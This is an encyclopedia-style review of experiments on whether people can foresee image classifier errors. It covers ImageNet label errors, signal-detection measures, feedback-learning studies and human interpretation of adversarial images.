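# Whether people can anticipate when image classifiers will fail

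## What it means to foresee a classifier's failure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The best-known list comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers routinely compare classifiers by the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (pictures set aside for testing) that each one labels correctly. Even the most accurate classifiers get some of them wrong. Foreseeing such a failure means predicting, before seeing the output, that the model will mislabel a given picture, or which wrong label it will give.

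Programs can also try to predict when a classifier will fail. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) complained that vision systems fail "abruptly without warning" and built ALERT, a method that estimates from the input image alone how likely a system is to fail on it. The results of experiments on whether people can do the same depend a good deal on what the experimenter counts as an error and which pictures the participants see.

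### The output and the label on file

A classifier computes a score for each of its classes and outputs the class with the highest score. Researchers call that top score, written as a percentage, the model's confidence. Confidence can be high even when the answer is wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a candle that a classifier labels "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face.

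Researchers usually count any output that differs from an image's recorded label as an error. This treats all errors alike, which not everyone finds sensible. Hendrycks and colleagues think confusing two similar breeds of terrier reveals less about a model's faults than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the mistakes that models still made on ImageNet and graded each one by severity.

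An image's original label may be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators re-annotated the ImageNet validation set from scratch, drawing boxes around the objects that stand out at first viewing. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, and 3.8% of the images contain nothing from the 1,000 classes. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so a model that outputs "suspension bridge" is marked wrong even though it correctly identifies what is in the picture.

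Pictures with several objects make the count of mistakes even less reliable. After the relabelling, a third of the images have more than one valid label. One photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a mobile phone and a mouse on it, but its only original label is "computer mouse", so the ordinary count treats "desk" as a mistake. Volkov and colleagues explain that the original label typically came from the search query that had retrieved the picture, so nobody had decided that the mouse was the subject. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes an earlier relabelling of 10,000 images, in which accuracy under the one-label count was 10% lower on pictures with several labels than on pictures with one. The gap disappeared when any valid label counted as correct.

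The share of labels judged wrong depends on who does the relabelling. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new annotations with an older set called ReaL. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of images according to the new annotations, excluding images the annotators were unsure of, and for 15.7% according to ReaL. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists another audit, which put the share of wrong labels at about 20%.

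EVA-02, the strongest model that Volkov and colleagues tested, has almost the same accuracy on the old labels (91.33%) as on the new ones (91.38%), because the gains and losses from relabeling nearly cancel out. On the 2,763 single-label pictures whose old label was wrong, EVA-02 outputs the corrected label 36% of the time, and all of those answers had been counted as errors. On other pictures it had output the wrong old label, and those answers, previously counted as correct, are now counted as errors.

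A study of foresight depends on these individual verdicts. If the test includes the "pier" photograph and a participant expects the model to get it right, the experimenter records a failure of foresight, even if the participant knew what the model would output.

### Predicting an error, predicting a label, checking an answer

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) uses a photograph of a barn that the paper's classifier labels "flagpole". An experimenter could use this photograph in several ways.

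In error prediction, the participant sees a photograph and says whether the model will label it correctly. In label prediction, the participant says which label the model will give. Label prediction is harder, because someone may sense that the model will mislabel a photograph of a barn without knowing that it will answer "flagpole". Researchers on explainable AI, who try to make models' outputs understandable to people, call label prediction forward simulation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

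Checking differs from foresight in that the participant sees the photograph together with the classifier's label, "flagpole", and decides whether to accept it. Much of the work on human oversight concerns checking. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the use of AI advice as telling correct advice from incorrect. Anyone who recognizes the barn in the photograph can reject "flagpole" without knowing anything about the model, so a good score at checking is not evidence of foresight.

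Experimenters withhold a classifier's output so that participants have to predict it rather than check it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had participants predict a simulated classifier's decisions about line graphs rather than photographs. Participants saw the actual decision after each prediction in 20 training trials, but not in the 20 test trials that followed. Some earlier experiments on explanations instead measured how accurately people classify with an AI's help. Baer and colleagues object that this accuracy could change because people trust or rely on the AI differently, even if their understanding of the model stayed the same.

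Many explanation methods also reveal the model's output, which makes predicting it trivial. Hase and Bansal therefore show people explanations for one set of examples and test their predictions on another.

### The scores

A participant guessing the model's label from 1,000 possibilities would almost never be right. Yang and colleagues instead ask participants to choose between two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", so guessing is right 50% of the time. For pictures that the model gets wrong, the options are the true class and the model's actual output. Participants therefore don't have to think of the wrong label themselves, and they predict an error by choosing it.

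Fidelity is the share of trials on which the participant's label matches the model's output. Seventy matches on 100 pictures make a fidelity of 70%, whether or not those labels are true of the pictures. (Writers on explainable AI also use the word for how closely an explanation reflects a model's workings, which is something else.)

Yang and colleagues split fidelity into sensitivity, which is fidelity on the pictures the model gets right, and specificity, which is fidelity on the pictures it gets wrong. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 pictures. A participant who predicts 68 of those 80 outputs has a sensitivity of 85%. If the same participant predicts the model's wrong label on 2 of the other 20 pictures, their specificity is 10%. Their overall fidelity is still 70%, so that figure alone doesn't show that they foresee almost none of the model's errors.

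Signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well someone tells a signal from noise, provides a second set of terms for error prediction. If the model's errors are the signal, a hit is an error that the participant predicted, and a miss is one that the participant did not. A false alarm is a predicted error on a picture that the model gets right, such as a warning about a zebra that the model correctly labels "zebra". *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines the hit rate as the number of hits divided by the number of signal trials. In a two-option task, the hit rate equals specificity, and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus sensitivity.

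The hit rate alone can mislead, because a person who predicts an error on every picture gets a perfect one. The usual remedy is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Imagine that each picture gives the participant some amount of doubt about the model. The doubts form one bell curve for pictures that the model gets right and another, higher up the scale, for pictures that it gets wrong. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is d′. At zero, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) puts it, the detector cannot distinguish signal from noise. The calculation needs only the two rates:

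d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A person who predicts 84% of the errors and raises false alarms on 16% of the correct pictures has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A person who predicts an error on half of each has a d′ of 0. Unhelpfully, signal detection writers call d′ "sensitivity" too.

d′ does not measure the criterion, which is how much doubt someone needs before saying "error". A cautious person who predicts only 50% of the errors, with false alarms on 2% of the pictures classified correctly, also has a d′ of about 2. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only performance and reliance, because they do not detect a shift in the criterion.

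### How often the model is wrong

If a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, a person who predicts "right" every time scores 95% without foreseeing any of the errors. Someone who predicts 4 of the 5 errors but raises 10 false alarms scores only 89%, despite showing real foresight.

Accuracy depends on how often the model errs as well as on how well the person can tell its failures from its successes. The table shows hypothetical participants whose behaviour stays the same while the model's error rate changes across image sets.

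| Participant | Errors predicted | False alarms | Accuracy, model wrong on 5% | Accuracy, model wrong on 50% | Accuracy, model wrong on two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an error | 0% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 33% |
| Cautious | 50% | 2% | 96% | 74% | 66% |
| Quick to doubt | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The cautious participant and the one who is quick to doubt have the same d′, and which of them scores higher depends entirely on the classifier's error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the cautious participant scores only one point higher than the one who never predicts an error, a difference that a small study could easily miss.

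Yang and colleagues gave each participant 150 trials, 50 with a correct output and 100 with a wrong one, and told them only that the "robot" sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who recognised every picture and always chose the true label would reach 100% sensitivity, 0% specificity and 33% fidelity, which is worse than guessing. Perfect belief projection, in which people predict that the classifier will choose the label they would choose, would produce these scores.

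Hase and Bansal, who worked with text and tables rather than images, required a prediction on every input and balanced their data between inputs the model got right and inputs it got wrong, so that participants could not succeed by naming the true label. Balancing makes the scores easier to interpret, but it makes the test less like the conditions under which people would use a model. If participants adopt a criterion for predicting errors that suits a model that is wrong half the time, they will produce mostly false alarms when they apply it to a model that is wrong on 5% of pictures.

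### Which pictures people see

An accurate model makes few errors, so experimenters who need many must search for them, and how they search determines what kind of error participants encounter. Yang and colleagues drew their classes from those on which the model was most and least accurate, along with the classes most easily confused with them.

The same participant can score well or badly depending on which of the model's errors a study includes. If the errors are all dark, blurred photographs, people find them hard themselves, suspect that the model will too, and score well. If the errors are sharp photographs of obvious objects, as with natural adversarial examples (unaltered photographs that many models label wrongly), people have no reason to expect a mistake and miss nearly all of them. Neither score is a good guide to how well people would predict the model's errors on a typical set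 of pictures.

Searching for images that classifiers get wrong also collects images with wrong labels, because even a model that recognises the object is marked wrong. Correctly labelled images are more often filtered out, since usually at least one model gets them right. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them get wrong. Of those with a decided annotation, 61% have a wrong label. Only 11% are what an experimenter would want, with a correct label, a single labelled object and no model that outputs a class present in the image. The problem remains with milder selection, since 28% of the images that one ResNet-50, a standard network, gets wrong have a wrong label.

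In an experiment built on such images, a participant who expects a sensible answer from the model may well be right and still be marked wrong. This problem affects label prediction less, because fidelity compares the participant's label with the model's output and needs no true label. But it returns when the experimenter splits the trials to measure sensitivity and specificity.

Inspecting pictures by hand seems to help limit label errors. ImageNet-A, a set of natural adversarial examples, contains pictures chosen by hand from those that models misclassified. Guo had one annotator label a sample of 200 without seeing any model outputs, and 10% of the labels turned out to be wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The annotator could decide on only 140 of the pictures, so the figure is rough.

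### Deciding when to check

Langer and colleagues note that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that overseers can act on a problem only if they receive the relevant cues in time and notice them. An overseer without time to inspect every output must choose which ones to inspect, and foreseeing failures would make that choice better than random.

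Suppose a model will mislabel 50 of 1,000 pictures. The participant who is quick to doubt sets aside 194 pictures for checking, including 42 of the 50 errors. A random 194 would include about 10. The cautious participant sets aside only 44 pictures, which include 25 errors, and misses the other 25. Whether the saved labour justifies missing those 25 depends on how much harm a wrong label does, which is little in a holiday album but possibly a great deal in a clinic.

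## From 2017: whether people learn a model's mistakes from feedback

The simplest way to teach someone when a model fails is to let them predict its behaviour, show them what it did, and repeat. Researchers who tried this between 2017 and 2019 got conflicting results. In one experiment people improved a good deal after 50 examples, but in another they did not improve across 137 examples.

### Fifty pictures and one question

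*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) studied a visual question answering model. Given a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color is the umbrella?", the model picks an answer from a fixed list of 1,000, so it works much like an image classifier whose task changes with the question. It answered 62.2% of questions correctly on the standard test set, compared with 83.3% for people.

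Many of the model's mistakes followed patterns. When asked the color of a small object, it often gave the dominant color of the whole scene. It had no mechanism for counting and often answered "2" to questions that began "How many". It also had no way to reject a question, so it would name a color for the grass in a picture without grass. The researchers suspected that lay people would not expect these patterns but could learn them from examples.

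The participants were workers on the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw a photograph and a question and did either error prediction, which the paper calls failure prediction, or answer prediction, the counterpart of label prediction. In answer prediction, they chose the exact answer they expected the model to give from the list of 1,000.

The researchers first measured how well people predict errors with no experience of the model. Eighty-eight people judged 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions and were right 59.88% of the time, slightly less than the 61.52% they would have scored by always predicting success. With successes and failures weighted equally, they scored 54.24%, against 50% for guessing. They expected the model to succeed on 75.46% of the pairs and were especially optimistic about counting. These figures imply that they predicted about 30% of the failures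 and wrongly predicted failure for about 21% of the correct answers. That is a d′ of roughly 0.27, only slightly better than guessing.

For the training experiment, the researchers picked seven common questions and gave each participant only one, paired with 100 different pictures, because trends in the model's answers are easier to spot when the question stays the same. During the first 50 pictures, the feedback group learned after each prediction whether the model had been right or, in answer prediction, what it had answered. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier pictures. The last 50 pictures were a test without feedback. A comparison group saw all 100 pictures without feedback.

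| Task | Score from a fixed response | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error prediction | 58.29% (always "correct") | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| Answer prediction | 31.43% (the model's favorite answer to each question) | 21.27% | 51.11% |

Some of the gain in answer prediction came from learning the model's vocabulary. Participants given the question "What time is it?" learned that the model answers "daytime" rather than a clock time, and those given "Is it raining?" learned that it usually answers "no", whatever the picture shows. But a score of 51.11% is well above what participants would get by guessing only the model's most common answers, so they probably also learned how the answer varies with the picture.

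The gain in error prediction is harder to interpret, because a participant who sees one question throughout can learn how often the model fails on it without learning which pictures it fails on. Suppose the model were right on 90% of pictures for four of the questions and on 16% for the other three, which would give the same overall accuracy as in the experiment, 58.29%. A participant who worked out only whether the model was usually right or usually wrong on their question, and predicted that every time, would score about 87% on average. The real questions may have differed much less than this, but the 13-point gain does not by itself show that people learned which pictures the model fails on. The 2017 paper also counts only 28 people in the comparison of feedback with no feedback, spread over both tasks and all seven questions.

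The researchers also tried to make the patterns more obvious. In a variant of answer prediction, the training phase showed montages of 4 to 16 pictures for which the model had given the same answer. Participants who saw montages guessed 68.7% of the answers correctly in training, against 49.3% for those who saw single pictures. But on the test, which used single pictures, the montage group scored 41.6%, against 51.1% for the others. The researchers think that looking for what a group of pictures has in common interfered with learning what distinguishes individual pictures.

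*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reported the same gains from feedback and a fuller set of tests of explanations. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of the parts of the picture and the words of the question that the model weighted most, or a saliency map made with a method called Grad-CAM. None significantly improved performance on either task when added to feedback. Nor did they help people who had received no feedback, or people who saw them only during training. When the researchers piloted the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

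Both papers report the human scores alongside those of programs that predict the same failures. A network modelled on ALERT, given the picture and the question, reached 65%, and one that used the model's scores for all 1,000 answers reached 81%. The people with feedback scored between the two after 50 examples, whereas the networks had about 81,000. The researchers did not conclude whether people or programs are better at this, and the constant question is a good reason for caution here too.

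### Practice without improvement

Bos, Glasgow and colleagues (2019), in *Mental models of AI-based systems*, used a more ordinary classifier. Participants saw a picture, predicted whether the classifier would label it correctly, and then received feedback. Their predictions were 69% accurate at the start and did not improve over 137 trials.

Participants drew on their own experience of seeing to explain the classifier. According to *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same laboratory, they tended to attribute aspects of human perception to it. Bos and colleagues called this "effective anthropomorphism". In Mueller's summary of their argument, in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020), assuming human-like cognition can be an effective starting point for understanding an AI system. Mueller adds that it can also lead to wrong predictions.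 That would fit a group whose score starts out reasonable and then stops improving. Someone who expects a classifier to struggle with cluttered or partly hidden objects will be right some of the time. But when it fails on a clear picture, they learn from the feedback that their assumption was wrong and still don't know what to assume instead.

An initial accuracy of 69% would not beat always predicting success if the classifier were right on 70% of the pictures, as it was in a study by Glasgow and colleagues. Their classifier judged whether photographs were related to baseball, and most of the unrelated ones showed other sports. Each of the 149 participants made predictions for three blocks of 20 pictures, with the classifier right on 14 in each block, and saw its actual output after every prediction. The study mainly tested whether similar pictures help people predict errors, but its control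 group received only feedback. That group averaged 12.0 correct predictions in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third, all below the 14 they would have scored by predicting success every time.

The control group recognised about 98% of the pictures correctly themselves. If they had always predicted that the classifier would agree with them, they would have scored close to 14, so trying to anticipate its errors lowered their scores. They may still have had some ability to foresee errors, since false alarms can hide it in an accuracy score, but that ability did not grow steadily. The rise in scores after the first block may reflect easier pictures as well as learning, since everyone saw the same pictures first. Different pictures cannot explain the later fall, because the researchers varied the order of the last two blocks.

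### An assembly line with known errors

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn a model's error boundary, meaning the conditions that separate the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. When people fail to learn a real classifier's errors, the experimenter usually cannot tell whether there was a pattern to find. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing when the machine would be wrong.

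Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, played a game set on an assembly line. As objects that varied in features such as color, shape and size went past, a simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each one as defective. Participants could accept the recommendation or click "compute" to get the right answer. The researchers had decided at random which kinds of object counted as defective, so nobody could check a recommendation by looking at the object. Participants could do well only by learning when Marvin was likely to err, so the game tested whether they could anticipate its mistakes, even though they saw its output.

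Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

This is positive only when p is above 80%. A sensible player therefore computes whenever the chance of an error is more than one in five, even if they think Marvin is probably right. The researchers chose these payoffs to imitate high-stakes decisions, in which the harm from a mistake far outweighs the benefit of a success. A click on "compute" therefore shows doubt, but not necessarily a prediction of error.

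Each error boundary was a formula such as "red and square", which meant that Marvin was wrong about every red square and right about everything else. A more complex boundary joined two such pairs, so Marvin was wrong about any object that was either red and square or small and circular. Because some features are more noticeable than others, the researchers gave different workers equivalent formulas, such as "blue and circle" in place of "red and square". They hired 25 workers for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some honest workers who had failed to learn, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

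With practice, the remaining workers' earnings approached those of a player who knew the boundary from the start. The paper follows one worker for whom Marvin was wrong about small circles. She first stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. Later she learned to override Marvin on the blue ones, then made a mistake on a red one again. After about 45 rounds she treated all small circles alike and made almost no further mistakes. The researchers inferred this sequence from her choices, so it does not show what rule, if any, she had in mind.

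Workers earned less when the boundary combined two pairs of conditions than when it had only one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. But longer rules were not always harder to learn. Among objects with the same number of features, workers earned more when a single rule listed more conditions, which the researchers attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

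The researchers then made the errors partly random and varied how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the formula and about objects that did not. The last column of the table follows from the payoffs.

| Wrong when the formula fits | Wrong when it does not fit | Average earnings from accepting when it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents |
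| 85% | 15% | 1 cent |

When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the formula, the share of workers who chose the better action rose to 100% over time, although more randomness made Marvin harder to trust. When errors could occur on either side of the boundary, the share stayed close to 50%.

Bansal and colleagues plausibly conclude that people find such two-sided boundaries hard to learn, but the payoffs may also have contributed. In that condition, accepting Marvin's recommendation on an object outside the formula earns 1 cent on average, with a 15% chance of losing 16 cents. A worker who understood the boundary perfectly might reasonably decide to compute every time. Because the game recorded choices rather than predictions, that worker's data would look the same as data from someone who had learned nothing.

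### Whether people must be able to state the boundary

Errors can also look random when they are not. Bansal and colleagues describe a "representation mismatch", in which a model distinguishes inputs that look the same to a person, so the person cannot understand why it succeeds on one and fails on the other. Perhaps the results conflict because people learn an error boundary from feedback only when they can describe it using features they perceive. They can do this for "small circles", but not for a boundary that depends on a faint texture in a photograph, so feedback about the texture would seem inconsistent.

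Real classifiers probably have both kinds of boundary. Mueller notes that people can usually recognise an object after someone rotates it, moves it to an unusual background or reduces it to a line drawing, but all of these changes affect classifiers. People can see such changes and could learn to expect errors from them. Answers at the wrong level of detail are even easier to describe. Many classifiers trained on ImageNet's classes have more than 100 classes for kinds of dog but no general class "dog", so they give an unfamiliar dog the name of a specific breed. Mueller's laboratory tested several classifiers and found that answers at the wrong level of detail were a major source of errors. A person could learn this pattern from a few examples, so a model's mistakes are not impossible to learn just because the images are photographs.

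The assembly-line game supports the explanation most clearly. Workers did well when a short description of visible features separated Marvin's errors from its successes, and badly when Marvin made errors both on objects that fit the description and on objects that didn't. However, all the rules in the game used features that workers could see. A direct test would need a condition in which Marvin's errors followed a perfectly regular rule based on a hidden feature, and random errors are only a substitute for that.

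The result of Bos and colleagues is consistent with the explanation but does not show that it is right. Their participants may have failed because the classifier's errors followed no rule that a person could see, or because there was a visible rule that they could not find in 137 trials. A photograph has far more features than an object on Marvin's assembly line, and workers in the game did worse as the number of features grew. One way to decide is to tell people the rule. If they can then use it, the difficulty was in finding it.

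The visual question answering experiments give mixed evidence for this explanation. Participants' comments mentioned three of the model's habits that are easy to put into words: it names the dominant color, responds to the most prominent object and counts badly. That fits the large gain in answer prediction. But the group given feedback on error prediction also improved on average, and some of its members could not say what they had learned. One wondered whether the model did better when an animal's face was visible but was "really not sure". If people can improve without being able to state a rule, the explanation is too strict. But neither paper matches the comments to the scores of the people who wrote them.

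Glasgow and colleagues compared participants' comments with their performance. One of the better performers wrote that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves, while weaker performers struggled to find any pattern. This is weak evidence that naming the right features helps, because people who predict well for some other reason may also find it easier to come up with a theory afterwards. The researchers also focused on comments from people who had done particularly well or badly, some of whom had seen similar pictures as well as feedback.

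The experiments differ in other ways that could explain the conflict without any appeal to what people can put into words:

- Chandrasekaran and colleagues kept the question constant, so their participants could improve by learning the model's success rate on that question. In Glasgow and colleagues' experiment the classifier's success rate was the same in every block, and always predicting success was already a better strategy than the one people used.
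- The gain in answer prediction started from a very low score. Participants had 1,000 answers to choose from and did not know which ones the model favored, so even a little experience helped. Someone who predicts only "right" or "wrong" has no vocabulary to learn.
- The question answering model was wrong more than a third of the time and had crude habits. Glasgow and colleagues' classifier was over 90% accurate on its whole collection of pictures, and the errors that remain in a good classifier may be less regular.
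- Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared people who had feedback with people who did not, whereas Bos and colleagues looked for improvement over successive trials. If people learn something in the first few trials and nothing afterwards, the first method can detect it more easily than the second.

A shortage of errors to learn from is a less convincing explanation. At the average success rate, a participant in the question answering experiment would have seen about 21 failures during training, while Glasgow and colleagues' participants saw 18 over three blocks.

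Keeping the question constant seems the most likely reason for the conflicting results on error prediction, because it lets people raise their scores without distinguishing between pictures. It cannot explain the whole gain in answer prediction, where people scored well above what they would have achieved by guessing the model's most common answers. People can evidently learn some of a model's tendencies from a few dozen examples when those tendencies are visible and come up often. None of the experiments establishes that people must also be able to state those tendencies. Little new evidence has appeared since, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

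### Trust and attention

Many more experiments measure how a classifier's errors change people's trust in it. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw how a simulated classifier labeled 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and the researchers varied when the mistake came and how serious it was. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. Their trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as on accuracy.

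Participants gave a single judgement of the classifier as a whole after seeing its output, and never had to say which image it would get wrong, so these ratings do not measure foresight. A person can reasonably trust a classifier that is right 13 times out of 14 without knowing where its next mistake will be, and someone who foresees that mistake exactly might give the same rating. One error is also far too few for anyone to learn the classifier's error boundary.

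Collecting a judgement for every image does not solve the problem if people can already see the label. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), Ingram, Moreton and colleagues had 74 people accept or reject a classifier's labels over 160 trials, half of them with cropped and blurred images. Trust depended mainly on whether the label was correct. Participants could often tell by comparing the label with the image, so the experiment measured their checking of labels rather than their ability to anticipate mistakes.

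Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, argue that trust and reliance do not show whether people notice errors. Someone who accepts a wrong label may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed it and accepted the label anyway. The researchers therefore looked for signs of distrust in visual attention. Participants first learned to sort abstract red and blue shapes into two types. In the main experiment, 51 participants saw pairs of shapes with right or wrong labels that the researchers had made up, and judged which of two events on the screen came first. The researchers used these judgements to estimate how much visual information participants could process at once and how they divided their attention between the two shapes.

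Participants processed less when both labels were wrong than when both were right, but this did not appear to help them judge the labels afterwards. Attention to a shape depended on how hard it was to categorise, and a wrong label did not increase it. Because the labels were already on the screen, even a clear effect would have shown only that participants reacted to visible errors, not that they could anticipate them.

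## From 2018: guessing how machines label adversarial images

People who learn a model's habits from feedback can use visible cues, such as a picture's main color. Adversarial images, which are made or altered so that a model gives them a label people would not, seemed to offer no such cues. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced patterns that they called "completely unrecognizable to humans" but that networks labeled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. One was white static that a network labeled "lion".

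Other researchers took such images as a sign that machines and people process pictures in very different ways. If so, nobody could look at an adversarial image and tell which label a machine would give it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, pointed out that few researchers had tested this assumption on people. They had noticed that some of the images make sense once you know the machine's label, so they tested whether people could pick out the label themselves. In a 2018 preprint, they reported that people did so more often than chance. Researchers have since disputed how much this result shows about foresight, or about human and machine vision.

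### The images

Zhou and Firestone collected adversarial images that other researchers had made, none of them with human vision in mind:

- Meaningless patterns. Some contain regular shapes and repeated lines, such as a round golden blob that a network labels "bagel". Others look like colored television static.
- Handwritten digits with some pixels changed, so that a network reads a 4 as a 7, for example.
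- Photographs with a small patch of noise near one corner. The patch can cover as little as 2% of the picture, yet a network labels a subway train "milk can".
- Computer-generated views of 3D objects with an added surface texture, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill" from several angles.

The researchers left out a well-known kind of adversarial image, in which tiny changes across a whole photograph make a network label a panda "gibbon". They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in such a picture, even with only two labels to choose from. In many of these images, the changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

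### Eight experiments

Each experiment had 200 participants from Mechanical Turk, except the last, which had 400. Zhou and Firestone told them about a machine that looks at pictures and says what they are, but sometimes "gives surprising answers", and explained that the pictures in the experiment had caused such answers. The participants had to guess what the machine had answered.

In the first experiment, people saw 48 patterns one at a time. For each pattern, they chose between the machine's label and a label drawn at random from those of the other 47 patterns. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

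A random foil can be easy to reject. Someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because bagels are that color. In the second experiment, Zhou and Firestone therefore used the machine's second choice as the foil, so participants had to choose, for example, between "bagel" and "pretzel". In two more experiments, they showed all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's label, while another answered "What is this?" without having to think about a machine.

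In another experiment, participants saw eight images of static together and chose the one that best matched a given label, with five photographs of the labelled object to help them. For the digits, they chose which other digit the machine had labelled each one as. For the photographs with patches and the 3D objects, they chose between the machine's label and another label picked at random, again with example photographs.

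| Images | Choice | Agreement by guessing | Average agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% | 94% |
| 48 patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% | 71% |
| 48 patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 2% | 10% | 88% | 79% |
| 48 patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% | 81% |
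| 8 static images | 8 images for each label | 12.5% | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered digits | 9 other digits | 11% | 16% | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| 106 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 60% | 83% | 78% |

Average agreement is the same as fidelity, except in the "What is this?" experiment, where people were not predicting the machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone reported the average only for the first experiment. The other averages come from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which reanalyzed Zhou and Firestone's public data.

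### How many people, and how often

The shares of people above chance are much more striking than the average scores, because someone can be above chance by a single answer. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if people wore blindfolds, about 26% would get two or more matches by luck and 37% would get exactly one, so this method would put about 45% of them above chance.

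The observed figures of 88% and 90% are well above that, so people did get some information from the patterns. But the average participant chose the machine's label for only about 5 of the 48, and none of the 335 people in these two experiments did so for half of them.

The journal eLife published the critique with its reviews, one of which was by Firestone. He compared the two measures to two ways of testing a diet. If someone claims that a diet is totally ineffective, learning that 95% of dieters lost some weight is informative, even if they lost little. He and Zhou had wanted to refute a similar claim, that the images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and he considered both measures valid for this purpose. Dujmović and colleagues withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound" and accepted that counting people can show whether agreement is above chance, but maintained that it can't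 show how much agreement there is.

The average is the more useful number for judging whether people can tell what a classifier will output, because it shows how often they are right, only 10% of the time.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post, applied a stricter test, counting participants as above chance only if their own scores were statistically distinguishable from guessing. In the first experiment 81% passed, but only 31% did when the foil was the machine's second choice, which is still far more than the few percent who would pass by luck. The post also found that participants in the digit experiment answered "8" most of the time, whichever digit the machine had read. Their average score of 16%, compared with 11% for guessing, is therefore even weaker evidence of insight than the small difference suggests.

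In the static experiment, scores rose over the eight trials although nobody received feedback. Zhou and Firestone thought people might get better at reading such images with practice. A simpler explanation, given in the blog post, is that all eight images stayed in view, so participants could rule out those they had already matched to a label.

### How the foil sets the score

One of the 48 patterns has crossing red lines that look a little like the stitching on a baseball, and the machine labels it "baseball". Suppose a participant notices only that the pattern has lines. If the foil is "penguin", they will pick "baseball", because penguins have no such lines. If the foil is "parallel bars", both labels fit and they have to guess. Over many such patterns, the same person would score 100% with the first kind of foil and 50% with the second, even though they know the same amount about the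 machine in both cases.

Dujmović and colleagues used ten of the patterns to test how people's choices depended on the foils, the labels offered alongside the machine's. Each of the 200 participants chose among four labels, so random guessing would match the machine's label 25% of the time. Half the participants saw random foils, and the rest saw foils that the researchers thought shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, the machine labels one pattern "volcano", and the pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve. Its foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a glowing curve.

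Average agreement was 49.8% with random foils and 28.5% with competitive ones. The second figure is statistically above chance, but barely. The network had given its label with more than 99% confidence, even though all the competing labels were among its options.

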